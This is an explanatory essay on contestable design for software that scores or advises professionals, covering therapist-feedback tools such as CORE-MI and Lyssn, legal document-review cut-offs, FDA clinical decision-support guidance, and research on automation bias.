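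A log of disagreements tends to miss scores that are too high, because people rarely complain about them. In the 2015 test, it might have recorded many of the 10 sessions that the software wrongly marked down but few of the 26 that it wrongly passed. Clients of the therapists in those 26 sessions would gain the most from a correction, but they don't see the report. Someone has to check a sample of the unchallenged scores to catch these errors.

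The later version let users attach notes to particular moments and utterances, which gave them a limited way to record disagreement. A note helps most if a supervisor reads it and can act on it. Flemotomos and colleagues describe notes as a way to comment on a session but don't describe a way for a note to change a score.

### The designers' stake in the tool

Four of the five people who wrote the 2017 paper had a financial interest in this technology by the time of the 2021 study. According to that study's disclosure, Hirsch, Narayanan, Imel and Atkins were among the co-founders of Lyssn.io and held shares in it. The company makes tools for training and supervising therapists and checking the quality of their work. Lyssn lists Atkins as chief executive and Imel as chief science officer. The National Institutes of Health gave the company a small-business grant to develop an existing prototype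 for use in an opioid treatment clinic.

Working on the tool showed its designers in detail how such a tool fails, and they published a frank account of the problems. It also gave them a reason to believe that good design could solve those problems, since the alternative was to keep software out of therapist evaluation altogether. The argument for contestability doesn't depend on their motives, but claims about how well the tool works would be more convincing coming from people with no stake in it.

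The company's designers may also face conflicting demands, because a clinic that pays for the software may mainly want scores it can compare, while its therapists want to be able to dispute them. Lyssn's current guide for motivational interviewing describes a report much like the original, with summary scores, ratings of the whole session and counts of behaviours. It also sets benchmarks for the score that averages empathy and partnership, where 3.5 is "fair" and 4.0 is "good", so a therapist just below either benchmark still has a reason to dispute the score.

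## Did therapists challenge the machine that graded them?

Some therapists did challenge it, in interviews with researchers, where nothing depended on their scores. For their 2018 paper, Hirsch and colleagues tested CORE-MI with 10 novice and 11 experienced counsellors. Each recorded a mock session of motivational interviewing, read the software's report on it and discussed the report with the researchers.

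The novices seemed willing to accept their scores because they saw the software as objective. The experienced counsellors were more likely to question a score that didn't match their own view of the session. In a group of 21 this difference is only suggestive, but it fits the 2017 paper's advice to give such software to experts first.

The experienced counsellors may have caught errors the novices missed, since the later version of the software was still bad at spotting non-adherent remarks. But therapists are not reliable judges of their own work either. *Enhancing the quality of cognitive behavioral therapy in community mental health* (Creed, Salama and colleagues, 2022) counts therapists' self-reports among the problematic measures of quality, because people are biased observers of themselves. A counsellor with twenty years' practice who rejects a low score may be right, or may have drifted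 from the method long ago. Someone would have to code the disputed sessions independently to find out.

Ten participants praised the report's clean, simple layout, but some had trouble understanding the measures. A counsellor who doesn't know what "spirit" covers has no basis for saying that the software scored it wrongly. The reports still prompted 18 participants to reflect on their use of particular techniques and seven to reflect on what they could improve. All 21 thought the tool could help with feedback and supervision, especially as a starting point for conversations between trainees and supervisors. Four worried that workplaces could misuse it.

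### The public account

A 2018 Northeastern University article called the results "overwhelmingly positive". Hirsch told the university that counsellors had found the technology accurate, insightful and useful. He attributed their high trust in the model to extensive news coverage of artificial intelligence and the public's generally favourable view of it. The article quotes one therapist's remark, "It's hard to argue with a computer", as a further sign of trust. The remark is also the title of a paper whose abstract mentions surveillance and workplace misuse, and there it reads more like a warning.

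If Hirsch was right that the trust came from news stories about artificial intelligence, it had little to do with how well CORE-MI recognised a reflection, and counsellors might have trusted a much worse version just as readily. Hirsch cautioned that the system could be wrong and encouraged therapists to speak up when they disagreed with it. But the counsellors thought CORE-MI was particularly valuable for people in training, who were the least inclined to disagree.

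The team's *Design feasibility of an automated, machine-learning based feedback system for motivational interviewing* (Imel, Pace and colleagues, *Psychotherapy*, 2019) reports that every participant found the system easy to use and was satisfied with the feedback. Ninety percent said they were likely to use the system in their practice, and 83 percent found the feedback consistent with their own view of how they had done. The sample again consisted of 10 novices and 11 experienced therapists, almost certainly the same people as in the 2018 study, so the figures add detail to that study but don't independently confirm it.

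The 83 percent may mean that the software judged the sessions well, or that the counsellors changed their minds about their sessions once they saw the scores. Novices who thought the software was objective had good reason to change their minds. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by having counsellors rate themselves before opening the report. Either way, only three or four people thought the feedback clashed with their own view overall, so the contrast between novices and experienced counsellors may rest on a handful of disagreements.

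The sessions also differed from real work because each lasted ten minutes, someone played the client, and no employer was waiting for the result. A counsellor whose job is at stake has more reason to dispute a low score, but also more reason to keep quiet in front of a manager who relies on those scores. Mock sessions can't show which reason would matter more.

These studies therefore show that some counsellors will question a score when a researcher asks about it, but not whether a feature for disputing scores would make them more accurate or whether employers would pay attention to the disputes. A direct test might plant known errors in some reports and give half the counsellors a way to dispute their scores. Researchers could then count how many errors each group got corrected, and how many accurate scores counsellors persuaded their supervisors to change. Without the second count, a feature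 that let counsellors raise any score by disputing it would look like a success.

### Eleven counsellors in an opioid clinic

A later study, *Improving the quality of counseling and clinical supervision in opioid treatment programs* (Peavy, Klipsch and colleagues, 2024), came closer to ordinary working conditions. It introduced Lyssn's software at a Seattle clinic with more than 1,400 patients. Lyssn's co-founders Imel and Atkins were co-authors.

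Eleven counsellors volunteered. Over nine months they recorded 426 sessions, about 5 percent of the roughly 7,920 possible if every patient had agreed. Three counsellors made two-thirds of the recordings and one made none. Six of the 11 left their jobs during the pilot.

The researchers held two focus groups with counsellors and two with supervisors. Counsellors liked the prospect of frequent feedback. One didn't want to wait for a supervisor who visited three times a year, and another, who belonged to a generation of gamers, welcomed having a score to improve. They also worried that police or child welfare agencies might subpoena the recordings for purposes unrelated to training.

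The supervisors found it harder to give feedback to counsellors who were doing badly, and thought that objective information from the report would make those conversations easier. They also expected some mistrust. One imagined that counsellors might fear being judged or getting into trouble, and one thought newer staff might be more open to the software because they were still "learning and absorbing". If the 2018 pattern holds, those newer staff would be the least likely to question its feedback.

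Peavy and colleagues see the appearance of objectivity as an advantage. They suggest it could remove favouritism, or the suspicion of it, from performance evaluations, and perhaps reduce turnover. That hope is reasonable, since the clinic had mostly judged counsellors by their paperwork, and a counsellor whose supervisor dislikes her may well prefer to be evaluated by a machine. However, a supervisor who uses the report because it seems objective has less reason to doubt it when a counsellor objects.

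Counsellors could attach comments to a recording, as they could in the later version of CORE-MI. The focus groups discussed how to use and review the report, how it might fit into supervision and what other measures counsellors would like. The topics that Peavy and colleagues list do not include what a counsellor should do about a score she believed to be wrong.

### From feedback to quality control

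Lyssn now sells its software beyond therapist training, to customers that include child welfare agencies and crisis call centres. The software transcribes each conversation and rates it on more than 75 measures. According to Lyssn's *Making continuous evaluation and improvement seamless and more intuitive*, more than 100 organisations in health, human services and crisis care rely on the company, which has analysed 4.3 million sessions.

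Lyssn's *The new standard of practice in health and human services* invites customers to imagine an expert evaluator who assesses every text, call and video. It also promises to make it easy to show that services follow approved methods for programmes such as Family First, a US government programme that funds services to help keep children out of foster care. Managers can get reports on a session, a team member, a group or the whole organisation, and Lyssn advertises an overview of who is doing well and who could use more support. Lyssn promotes the software to health systems and insurers as an aid to value-based care, in which payment depends partly on quality or results.

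None of this amounts to the misuse that four counsellors feared in 2018. A manager who learns that someone is struggling may respond with coaching, and a crisis line has good reason to check how its staff handle suicidal callers. But the scores are now intended for managers and insurers, among others, and the 2017 paper warned about those two groups' interests. An agency that must show fidelity to keep its funding also has a stake in high scores.

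Whether an employee can formally dispute a score is harder to establish. Lyssn's page on quality improvement doesn't mention a way to do so, so a worker couldn't learn her options there. But a sales page needn't describe every feature, and a customer could set up its own procedure.

Lyssn seems to have most of what such a procedure would need. Besides the comment feature, it has human coders who continually rate sessions to check how well the algorithms perform. Creed and colleagues describe both but don't mention any link between them. If they were linked, a therapist who objected to a score could have her session rated by a coder who had never met her or her supervisor.

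Cost would limit how often that happened. Creed and colleagues estimate that human ratings of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps clients examine and change unhelpful thoughts and habits, cost $100 to $125 per session in a Philadelphia training programme. That was more than the clinic earned from the session. But a clinic might be able to afford a second opinion on the few sessions that therapists dispute.

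### What does 90 percent of human performance mean?

Lyssn says that its software matches 90.7 percent of human performance in evaluating CBT. A therapist might take this to mean that nine scores in ten are right, and hesitate to challenge hers. Creed and colleagues, several of whom work for Lyssn or helped found it, explain how they calculated a similar figure. They compared the software's agreement with human raters to the raters' agreement with each other. In slightly simplified notation, let *m* be the correlation between the software's scores and a human's, and *h* the correlation between two humans' scores. The software's share of human reliability is then

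*m* / *h*.

In their example, *m* is 0.75 and *h* is 0.80, so the software reaches 94 percent of human reliability. It would also reach 94 percent if *m* were 0.47 and *h* were 0.50, but then a therapist would have little reason to trust a score from either the software or the humans. If Lyssn calculates its advertised figure in the same way, that figure compares the software with a human rater but doesn't measure how often either is right.

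Creed and colleagues set a target of 80 percent of human reliability on each of the 11 items in a widely used CBT rating scale. The software matched the human raters on the total score and met the target on every item except "understanding", which concerns how well the therapist grasps the client's point of view. Like CORE-MI's empathy score, this item depends on the whole conversation and is hard to dispute line by line.

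Small errors can also matter near a pass mark. By the end of the Philadelphia programme, therapists averaged 41.2 out of 66 on this scale, just above the conventional competence threshold of 40. About 80 percent reached competence, up from 2 percent before training. With the average so close to the threshold, a two-point error could change whether many of them passed.

### What the trials measure

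Early research on these tools was mainly about whether they worked and whether therapists liked them. *Technology-Based Methods for Training Counseling Skills in Behavioral Health*, a scoping review, found that research on Lyssn had focused on development, proof of concept and acceptability. *Attitudes Toward the Adoption of 2 Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Mental Health Tools* surveyed prospective psychotherapists about whether they would adopt a feedback tool modelled on CORE-MI.

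Creed and colleagues planned a more demanding test, Project AFFECT, with 50 therapists and at least 1,875 clients at five community clinics in Philadelphia. All five clinics would start with their usual supervision, plus software that only recorded and shared sessions. Every two months, a researcher would draw a sealed envelope naming the next clinic to get the full system, until all five had it. The clinics still waiting would serve as the comparison.

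The trial's main outcomes are therapists' skill in cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), clients' symptoms and how many clients drop out. These matter more than whether therapists enjoy the software. If clients recover faster, that would be a strong argument for using the software even if it sometimes scores therapists unfairly. The trial would still not show whether the therapists who objected were right, or what their supervisors did about the objections.

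Some evidence links the scores to clients' improvement. In its review of 2025, Lyssn describes an analysis of nearly 3,000 psychotherapy sessions in which therapists whom software rated as asking more open questions and using more reflections tended to have clients whose symptoms improved more. This supports using such measures to study therapists in general, but it doesn't show that the software scored any particular session fairly. Therapists who reflect more may also differ in other ways that help their clients.

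The same review reports that 96 percent of learners using a training tool for CBT for psychosis found its feedback accurate. In a related study, the software's ratings closely matched those of human experts, so the learners may well have been right. But learners were the group that deferred most in 2018, so their approval is weaker evidence of accuracy than the experts' ratings.

### Language models as supervisors

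By 2026, researchers were using large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, both to score therapy and to write the feedback. *Toward Accessible Psychotherapy Training Using AI-Driven Interactive Patient Avatars* (2026) describes a prototype in which therapists practise acceptance and commitment therapy on a virtual patient. A model acting as supervisor scores each of the therapist's remarks, and an indicator turns green if the remark fits the therapy and red if it doesn't. The model reads the whole conversation but bases its score mainly on the latest remark. It could therefore consider a patient's earlier admission that he had been drinking, but in a real session it would miss the smell of alcohol unless someone mentioned it.

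A trainee practicing with a virtual patient can ignore a mistaken red light, but more may depend on feedback about therapy sessions, which is the subject of *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026). Three mental health experts compared pairs of feedback reports and judged which was clearer and easier to act on. They also rated single reports, partly on whether they would feel comfortable giving them to someone they supervised. The experts were judging the feedback as supervisors, and a therapist may dispute a report that a supervisor is comfortable giving.

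The same paper addresses bias in the models' scores with a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. Suppose a model judges that 60 percent of a clinic's 1,000 sessions meet a standard. Experts rate a random sample of 100 and pass 66 of them, whereas the model passes only 58. The model is too harsh by 8 percentage points on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the clinic is

60 + (66 − 58) = 68 percent.

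The correction gives a clinic director a better estimate of how her staff are doing overall, and it requires human ratings for only a tenth of the sessions. But it doesn't change any individual therapist's score. It implies that the model wrongly failed about 80 sessions or more, without identifying which ones. Someone has to listen to recordings again to find them, and the therapists who dispute their scores could suggest where to start.

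## Why should lawyers and doctors be able to challenge their software?

CORE-MI scored the people who used it, but most decision-support software in law and medicine assesses something else, such as a document or a patient, and the lawyer or doctor remains answerable for the result. In *Shaping Our Tools*, Deirdre Mulligan, Daniel Kluttz and Nitin Kohli of the University of California, Berkeley, argued that these professionals also need to be able to challenge their software. They posted the work online in January 2019 and published it as a book chapter in August 2020. The preprint's abstract is about software that advises clinicians, while the published chapter's main example is software that helps lawyers sort documents.

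The three researchers feared that professionals would lose control of their decisions but still be blamed for them. They cite Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person who works with an automated system can end up absorbing the blame when it fails, much as part of a car crumples to absorb the force of a crash. They also cite a 1981 US appeal case about pilots who had relied on a badly designed chart that showed different views of the terrain at different scales. The trial court found that the pilots had not been negligent. The appeal court rejected the view that a careful pilot could rely on a chart's graphics and disregard its words and figures, and it divided the fault.

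A pilot can at least compare a drawing with the figures beside it, but a doctor may have nothing similar to check when a model rates her patient as high-risk.

### Rules that no expert wrote

Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli see three problems in using learned models for expert work. They call the first "design by data". Because a model's rules come from data instead of from specialists, a doctor may never have had a chance to object that, say, the temperature in a rule about pneumonia was too high.

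How much it matters that professionals can challenge a model depends on what the model predicts. Some models predict events that anyone can check against records, such as whether a patient returns to hospital within thirty days. Other models try to reproduce an expert's judgement, such as whether a patient has pneumonia. Only someone with medical training can assess those predictions, and the model learned from doctors' opinions. If those doctors tended to miss pneumonia in younger patients, the model could learn to miss it too and still agree with its training data almost perfectly.

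The second problem is opacity. A doctor can follow some learned models, such as a short decision tree made up of yes-or-no questions. Neural networks and models that combine many others are much harder to follow. An expert then has to infer how the model reached its prediction, for instance by changing a patient's age and seeing whether the predicted risk changes.

Such experiments are less useful because the model's behaviour can vary between cases and over time. A doctor who learns that age hardly affects one patient's score can't assume the same for the next patient, or for the same patient after the developer has retrained the model. A good doctor also treats two patients differently and changes her mind when new research appears, but her colleagues can ask her why. A model's user may be unable to tell whether a change reflects better evidence or an error in the latest data.

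### What disclosure leaves out

The usual remedy for opacity is transparency. Together, US privacy, freedom-of-information and credit laws require disclosure of a system's existence and scope, how it reaches decisions, and the data and reasons behind an individual result. The E-Government Act of 2002 also requires agencies to assess the privacy effects of new technology, and these assessments can reveal why an agency chose a particular design.

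None of this helps a doctor very much. She already knows that her hospital has the software, and access to its decision rules would help only if she could understand them. Reasons for a single result are easier to understand, but *Shaping Our Tools* points out that laws that provide them serve individual rather than collective understanding. So a doctor who learned why the model rated one patient as high-risk would not discover that it underrated the risk for a whole group of others.

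Academic disciplines also disagree about what a developer should disclose. Computer scientists usually want an explanation of a model's inner workings or its outputs. Statisticians and social scientists also want to know how the developers collected and cleaned the data, which method they chose and where they set the thresholds, partly so that others can repeat the work. This broader disclosure is more useful to professionals because it shows them human choices that they might have made differently. Even doctors with no opinion about a neural network's weights will have one about whether the developers should have excluded patients who died within a day of admission.

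### Four features of an explanation

If a doctor can't make sense of full disclosure, a developer might give her an explanation instead. To test how well that would work, Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli used the computer scientist Tim Miller's 2017 review of more than 200 social science articles on how people explain things to each other. Miller found that explanations are causal, contrastive, selective and social. The Berkeley researchers applied each feature to an imaginary model that rates a patient's risk of breast cancer as low, medium or high.

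A causal explanation answers the question "Why did the model rate this patient as high-risk?" A developer can often answer it, but the answer describes correlations the model has learned, which may not be causes of the disease. For example, if the model gives weight to how often a woman has visited a clinic, her visits can raise her rating even though they don't cause cancer. The explanation would be true of the model but could mislead a doctor who took it as a statement about the disease.

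People also tend to want to know why one thing happened instead of another. A contrastive explanation would tell the doctor why the model chose "high" over "medium", perhaps because of a relative's diagnosis. This suits machine learning much better than a causal explanation does, since a classifier chooses among fixed alternatives, and the three researchers think it also conveys more about the system. People's preference for contrast is hardly an argument against explanation. The main weakness of contrastive explanation is that the doctor can only ask about the alternatives the developers included. If she suspects that the scan belongs to a different patient, asking "why not medium?" doesn't address her concern.

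Deciding which reasons the software should show is also difficult. A doctor explaining a diagnosis mentions only a few decisive reasons. A model may use 500 features, and nobody could learn much from a list of all of them, so the software has to pick a few. The right few may differ from patient to patient and change over time. A short list may also leave out the feature that the doctor would have disputed, and she wouldn't know to ask about it.

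Finally, explanation is social because it passes knowledge from one person to another. A doctor can adapt her explanation to what the patient already knows. A model's internal logic may not translate into anything a person could use, particularly when the effect of one feature depends on several others. Mulligan and her co-authors suggest that knowledge may sometimes have to pass from the human to the machine instead.

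They concluded that professionals need "something stronger than transparency and explainability", the ability to challenge a model's predictions. The difficulties they describe are real but don't directly support that conclusion, because a doctor who gets no intelligible reason for a rating also has less to go on when she challenges it. Some of their own proposals reflect this, since they want contestable systems to provide information about training data, inputs and decision rules. Their argument is more convincing as a claim about priorities, in which designers should judge an explanation by whether it helps a professional question and correct the tool, and even a clear explanation is inadequate if she can't act on it.

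### Challenging a tool during ordinary use

A lawyer might use software that marks an email as irrelevant to a lawsuit and explains that the email contains few of the terms common in relevant documents. If the software offers only that explanation, she can overrule it for this email or complain to someone else, but it will treat the next similar email the same way.

A contestable system would let her pursue the disagreement as part of her work. She might ask which of her earlier labels had lowered the score, correct one, and see at once which other documents' scores changed. If she had noticed that the company's staff used "gardening" to mean price-fixing, she could teach the software this usage, which its developers had no way of knowing. Professionals would then keep reshaping the tool as they used it. *Shaping Our Tools* took its design principles from the 2017 psychotherapy paper.

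The paper describes several expected benefits of letting professionals challenge their software. They could catch a mistaken assumption before it did harm, learn how the tool reaches its results by using it, and be reminded of their own duties when they might neglect them. Responsibilities would be clearer from the start, so courts wouldn't have to work them out after a failure. The habits of software developers would also be less likely to displace those of doctors and lawyers unnoticed.

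These were predictions, and the evidence behind them came mostly from other settings. One cited study found that drivers of an electric car were less anxious when the display showed the remaining range as a gradient rather than a single number. Another found that people could make better decisions when a weather forecast included its uncertainty. Both studies suggest that people benefit from seeing how uncertain a system's output is, but they didn't test whether experts improve a model by challenging its output. Experts could well make it worse, since the human coders who trained CORE-MI often disagreed about what counted as a simple reflection.

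The Berkeley researchers could not point to a finished example of contestable design, which was still a research agenda. They expected different professions and situations to require different information and interactions, and they named some early tools that might contribute.

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, explains single predictions. Suppose a model gives an email an 80 percent probability of being relevant. LIME makes many copies of the email with random words missing and runs each copy through the model. If removing "rebate" lowers the probability sharply and removing "Tuesday" barely changes it, "rebate" mattered more. LIME fits a simple model to these results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original, and shows the user the most influential words. A companion method, SP-LIME, picks a small set of representative cases so that the user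 can judge the model more generally.

Google's What-If Tool, released in 2018, lets users change a detail in a case and see how the prediction changes, compare two models on the same data, or see how the results differ under different definitions of fairness.

The Berkeley researchers acknowledged that LIME and the What-If Tool supply information, and would support contestation only as part of an interface that let professionals explore and respond. A lawyer who learns from LIME that the model relies heavily on the word "rebate" still needs a way to act on that. Interactive machine learning offers one, and other research let experts question a finished model as they worked.

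The researchers also made a more modest recommendation, which a developer could follow without solving any of the harder problems. "At the very least", they wrote, professionals should choose settings, such as thresholds, for the case at hand, and those settings should stay visible to everyone who uses the system.

### Where to draw the line in a lawsuit

In a US civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. A large company may have millions of emails to search. Predictive coding is software that learns from lawyers' labels which documents are relevant, then ranks or sorts the rest. *Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review* (2019) notes that lawyers typically use it to find "responsive" documents, meaning those within the scope of a request or subpoena.

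The software usually gives each document a score, and someone has to decide how high a score is high enough. Take an invented case with 100,000 documents, of which 5,000 are relevant. In practice nobody would know that number in advance. The legal team considers two cut-offs:

| | Higher cut-off | Lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Documents returned | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Relevant documents returned | 4,000 | 4,750 |
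| Relevant documents missed | 1,000 | 250 |
| Recall | 80% | 95% |
| Precision | 67% | 40% |

Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the software finds, so the higher cut-off achieves

4,000 / 5,000 = 80 percent.

Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant, which for the same cut-off is

4,000 / 6,000 ≈ 67 percent.

The lower cut-off adds 6,000 documents to review, 750 of them relevant. If a lawyer's review costs $2 per document, the team pays an extra $12,000, or $16 for each additional relevant document. That may be too much in a dispute over an unpaid invoice, but in a fraud case a single email among the 750 could decide the outcome. US federal rules limit discovery to what is proportionate to the needs of the case, so whoever sets the cut-off is making a legal judgement, even if they think of it as a technical setting.

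An engineer who chose the cut-off by maximising accuracy could go badly wrong. The higher cut-off misclassifies 3,000 documents (2,000 irrelevant ones returned and 1,000 relevant ones missed), which makes it 97 percent accurate. The lower one finds nearly every relevant document, but it misclassifies 7,500 and is 92.5 percent accurate. Software that returned nothing would misclassify only the 5,000 relevant documents, making it 95 percent accurate, which is higher than the lower cut-off.

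The cut-off is one of several such choices. *Empirical Evaluations of Preprocessing Parameters' Impact on Predictive Coding's Effectiveness* (Chhatwal, Huber-Fliflet and Keeling, 2019) reports that the learning algorithm and text-preparation settings can strongly affect a tool's accuracy. Many products fix both in advance, so lawyers control only the example documents. A law firm could choose its examples carefully and still get poor results because of a decision it never knew about.

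Giving lawyers control of these settings protects their professional judgement but not the other side. The lawyer who picks the cut-off works for the party that holds the documents, and that party may not want some of them found. Her opponent is harmed by the missed documents but never sees the screen. He would need a different check, such as a random sample of the documents the software left out. In a sample of 1,500, he would expect to find about 16 relevant documents at the higher cut-off and about four at the lower.

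### Lawyers who didn't ask

While developing the general argument, two of the researchers also studied how lawyers used these products. For *AI, Professionals, and Professional Work*, Mulligan and Kluttz (2019) interviewed representatives of the companies that develop and sell document-review software, and the legal professionals who decide whether and how to use it. They wanted to know how workplace structures, professional rules and the software itself shape what lawyers understand about their tools. They presented the work in April 2019 at We Robot, a conference on law and robotics, and published it in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* the same year. Data & Society's *Algorithms on the Shop Floor* (2019) also lists it among the papers at a workshop that June.

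They found that pressure to cut costs was driving lawyers to adopt the software, and that the companies selling it were changing relationships between lawyers and clients. Following the reasoning in *Shaping Our Tools*, they recommended rules and institutions that would bring lawyers into "deeper conversation" with the software. Otherwise, they argued, lawyers would passively accept its output and could question it only through legal procedures outside the system.

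*Who needs imagination?* (Lurie and Mulligan, 2021), a later paper, was less encouraging about how much lawyers wanted that conversation. It drew on 20 interviews with US legal professionals who designed, used or bought document-review tools, and on 15 hours of training videos. Many interviewees were reluctant to discuss the software in any depth and suggested talking to someone else at their firm, even though they had put themselves forward, or been recommended by colleagues, as leaders in its use. A senior partner described his profession's attitude as "oh, it's AI. It's magic." About three-quarters of the main training video from Relativity, the industry's leading company, covered how to navigate the screens.

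One trainer recalled a colleague saying she could fly on a plane without knowing how it stays up. He replied that this was fine for passengers but not for pilots. A lawyer who signs off on a search is closer to a pilot, because she remains professionally responsible for it.

Lurie and Mulligan offer several reasons for the lack of curiosity. Firms had come to rely on new specialists in statistics and information retrieval, and lawyers were happy to leave the workings of the software to them. Many of these specialists worked for the vendors, who increasingly had contracts with the law firms' clients. A corporate client might choose the software itself, often as part of a larger package, and care mainly about the bill. Marketing materials often cited a 2012 RAND study that found such tools cut discovery costs by up to 70 percent.

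The courts gave lawyers little reason to look more closely. In 2012 a New York federal judge accepted computer-assisted review in appropriate cases. In 2017 another court declined to supervise how parties trained their software unless there was good cause, such as gross negligence or a failure to produce documents known or likely to exist. When both sides agreed on a method, judges generally put the agreement into an order. One consultant said he had almost never seen a statistical measure in such an agreement that could withstand basic scrutiny.

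Lawyers did worry about one kind of error, the accidental release of a privileged document, such as a client's request for legal advice, though the parties usually agreed in advance that either side could take such a document back. Lawyers generally worried little about relevant documents that the software had missed. When they checked its work, they almost always checked the documents it had selected for release. In the invented case above, they would check the 6,000 returned documents but not the other 94,000, which included 1,000 that should have gone to the other side.

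The consultants in this study sell the expertise that they say lawyers lack, so some of their remarks deserve caution. Twenty interviews also can't show how common these attitudes were. But the study exposes a weak point in the case for contestable design. The lawyers already had some of the control and information that such design recommends, since they chose the training examples and could view the prediction for every document. Lurie and Mulligan suspect that this access gave them an illusion of understanding and made them less curious. A better interface might make them more curious, or they might leave its additional controls at the default settings.

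Self-interest probably matters too, because people have a stronger motive to understand a system that evaluates them. CORE-MI graded its therapists, while the legal software didn't evaluate these lawyers. One interviewee did see a personal risk, however. He could blame a contract lawyer for missing something, but if the software missed it, he said, "I would be blamed."

Lawyers haven't always been so passive. *An Uncommon Task* (2022) recounts the history of the Legal Track, a series of experiments from 2006 to 2011 in which lawyers and computer scientists jointly designed tests of document-review software. It begins with the US government's racketeering case against Philip Morris, one of the first in which lawyers widely recognised that manual review and keyword searches were no longer adequate. Some litigators feared that the growth in electronic records would stall large cases indefinitely,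 and the cost of discovery often exceeded the sum in dispute. Lawyers therefore had a professional reason to find out which methods worked, and the Legal Track let them do so. This suggests that institutions can make lawyers curious about their software when an interface alone might not. However, the Legal Track tested methods outside live cases, so it gave lawyers no direct way to question the software they used in their own work.

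### The exemption for clinical software

In December 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision-support software from medical device rules, a change that seems to favour letting professionals challenge their software. Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli took this as a sign that Congress preferred human expert reasoning, and argued that contestable systems would fit well with such rules. Clinicians who use exempt software have to catch errors that an official review might have found.

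On 6 January 2026, the regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), replaced its 2022 guidance on the exemption. It issued a further version on 29 January. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, called the first update incremental because it relied on the same statutory framework. The guidance explains how the agency interprets the law and is not binding.

According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), exempt software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, such as laboratory results and treatment guidelines. It must support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. It must also enable the professional to independently review the basis for each recommendation.

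A program that uses guidelines to list tests and treatments for a patient with symptoms of pneumonia can be exempt from classification as a medical device. A program that looks for pneumonia in a chest X-ray is a device, however clear its explanations are. Software that advises patients or their carers is also a device, because Congress wrote the exemption for recommendations to healthcare professionals.

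To support independent review, the FDA advises developers to state which professionals and patients the software is for and what information it needs. They should describe its method in plain language, along with the data behind it and the results of any validation studies, so that a doctor can judge whether the patients in those studies resemble hers. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data about her own patient. This advice applies even if the software is complex or proprietary. The FDA warns against information overload and recommends putting the most important details first.

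This is close to the broad transparency that statisticians expect, and it would answer several of the complaints in *Shaping Our Tools*. But a doctor who finds that the basis for the software's recommendation is wrong can only disregard the recommendation. The agency's recommendations on independent review don't include a way for her to correct the model, record her objection or change a threshold. A product can follow them all without being contestable in the Berkeley researchers' sense.

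The guidance also covers software that offers a single recommendation. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its example is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The policy is sensible, since adding bad options to the list would help nobody. But it makes the doctor's review harder, because she no longer sees which options the software rejected. The developer also has to judge in advance when one recommendation is enough.

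Urgency also affects whether software falls under the same policy. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can qualify, but a version that predicts an event within the next 24 hours cannot. The FDA reasons that a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. According to the National Law Review, the FDA's 2026 guidance dropped most of the language that automatically excluded time-critical software under the third condition, but the agency told developers it would weigh urgency under the fourth.

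The agency links urgency to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A doctor in a hurry is more likely to follow bad advice, or to fail to act because the software didn't prompt her. The exemption depends on whether the software is intended to let doctors check its advice. The agency says some developers may need to test usability, but it doesn't require them to show that doctors check the advice in ordinary practice.

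## Why was a human in the loop judged not enough?

The FDA's exemption relies on a doctor who can check her software's recommendations, and many other rules rely on a similar reviewer. Contestable design would add much less if these reviewers reliably caught a machine's mistakes, but the researchers who proposed it doubted that they would. No founding paper sets out the whole argument, however, and *Shaping Our Tools* even presents contestable design as compatible with human review.

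A reader who pieces the argument together from several works finds five premises:

1. People who review a machine's output tend to accept it.
2. A reviewer who sees only the output has no grounds for disagreeing with it.
3. The reviewer may take the blame for a result she could barely influence.
4. The person affected cannot start the review or add facts to it.
5. An override corrects one case and leaves the system as it was.

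The claim that reviewers go along with machines comes from research on automation bias. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, explained how reviewers can end up with the blame. Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, discussed what the reviewer knows and what the affected person can do. Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli made the point about overrides.

Each premise needs its own evidence, because some could be true and others false. For example, a reviewer with perfect judgement could not help a loan applicant who had no way to reach her.

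### How often do reviewers go along with a mistake?

*Shaping Our Tools* cites a 2012 review of automation bias by Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt. They examined 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and human-computer interaction, according to a summary on the blog Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care (2026). When they pooled results, wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent. If doctors working alone would get 20 cases in 100 wrong, they would get about 25 wrong after bad advice. The figure applies only when the software errs, and good advice at other times may prevent more mistakes than bad advice causes.

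A later experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product. They made its first 10 suggestions correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

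| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, as it seemed to with the counsellors who tried CORE-MI, but even the most experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The figures don't predict what would happen in a clinic, where a product might err less often than this one did. They also don't show how the same radiologists would have rated those mammograms without a suggestion.

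*Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* summarises three experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which participants saw numerical predictions about three teachers. Some participants believed that an algorithm had produced the numbers, and others that a human expert had. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, and in the third experiment, with civil servants, they were less likely to. People may therefore defer to advice in general, whether or not it comes from a computer. A loan officer who accepts any official-looking number is still a weak check on a model, just as she would be on a human adviser.

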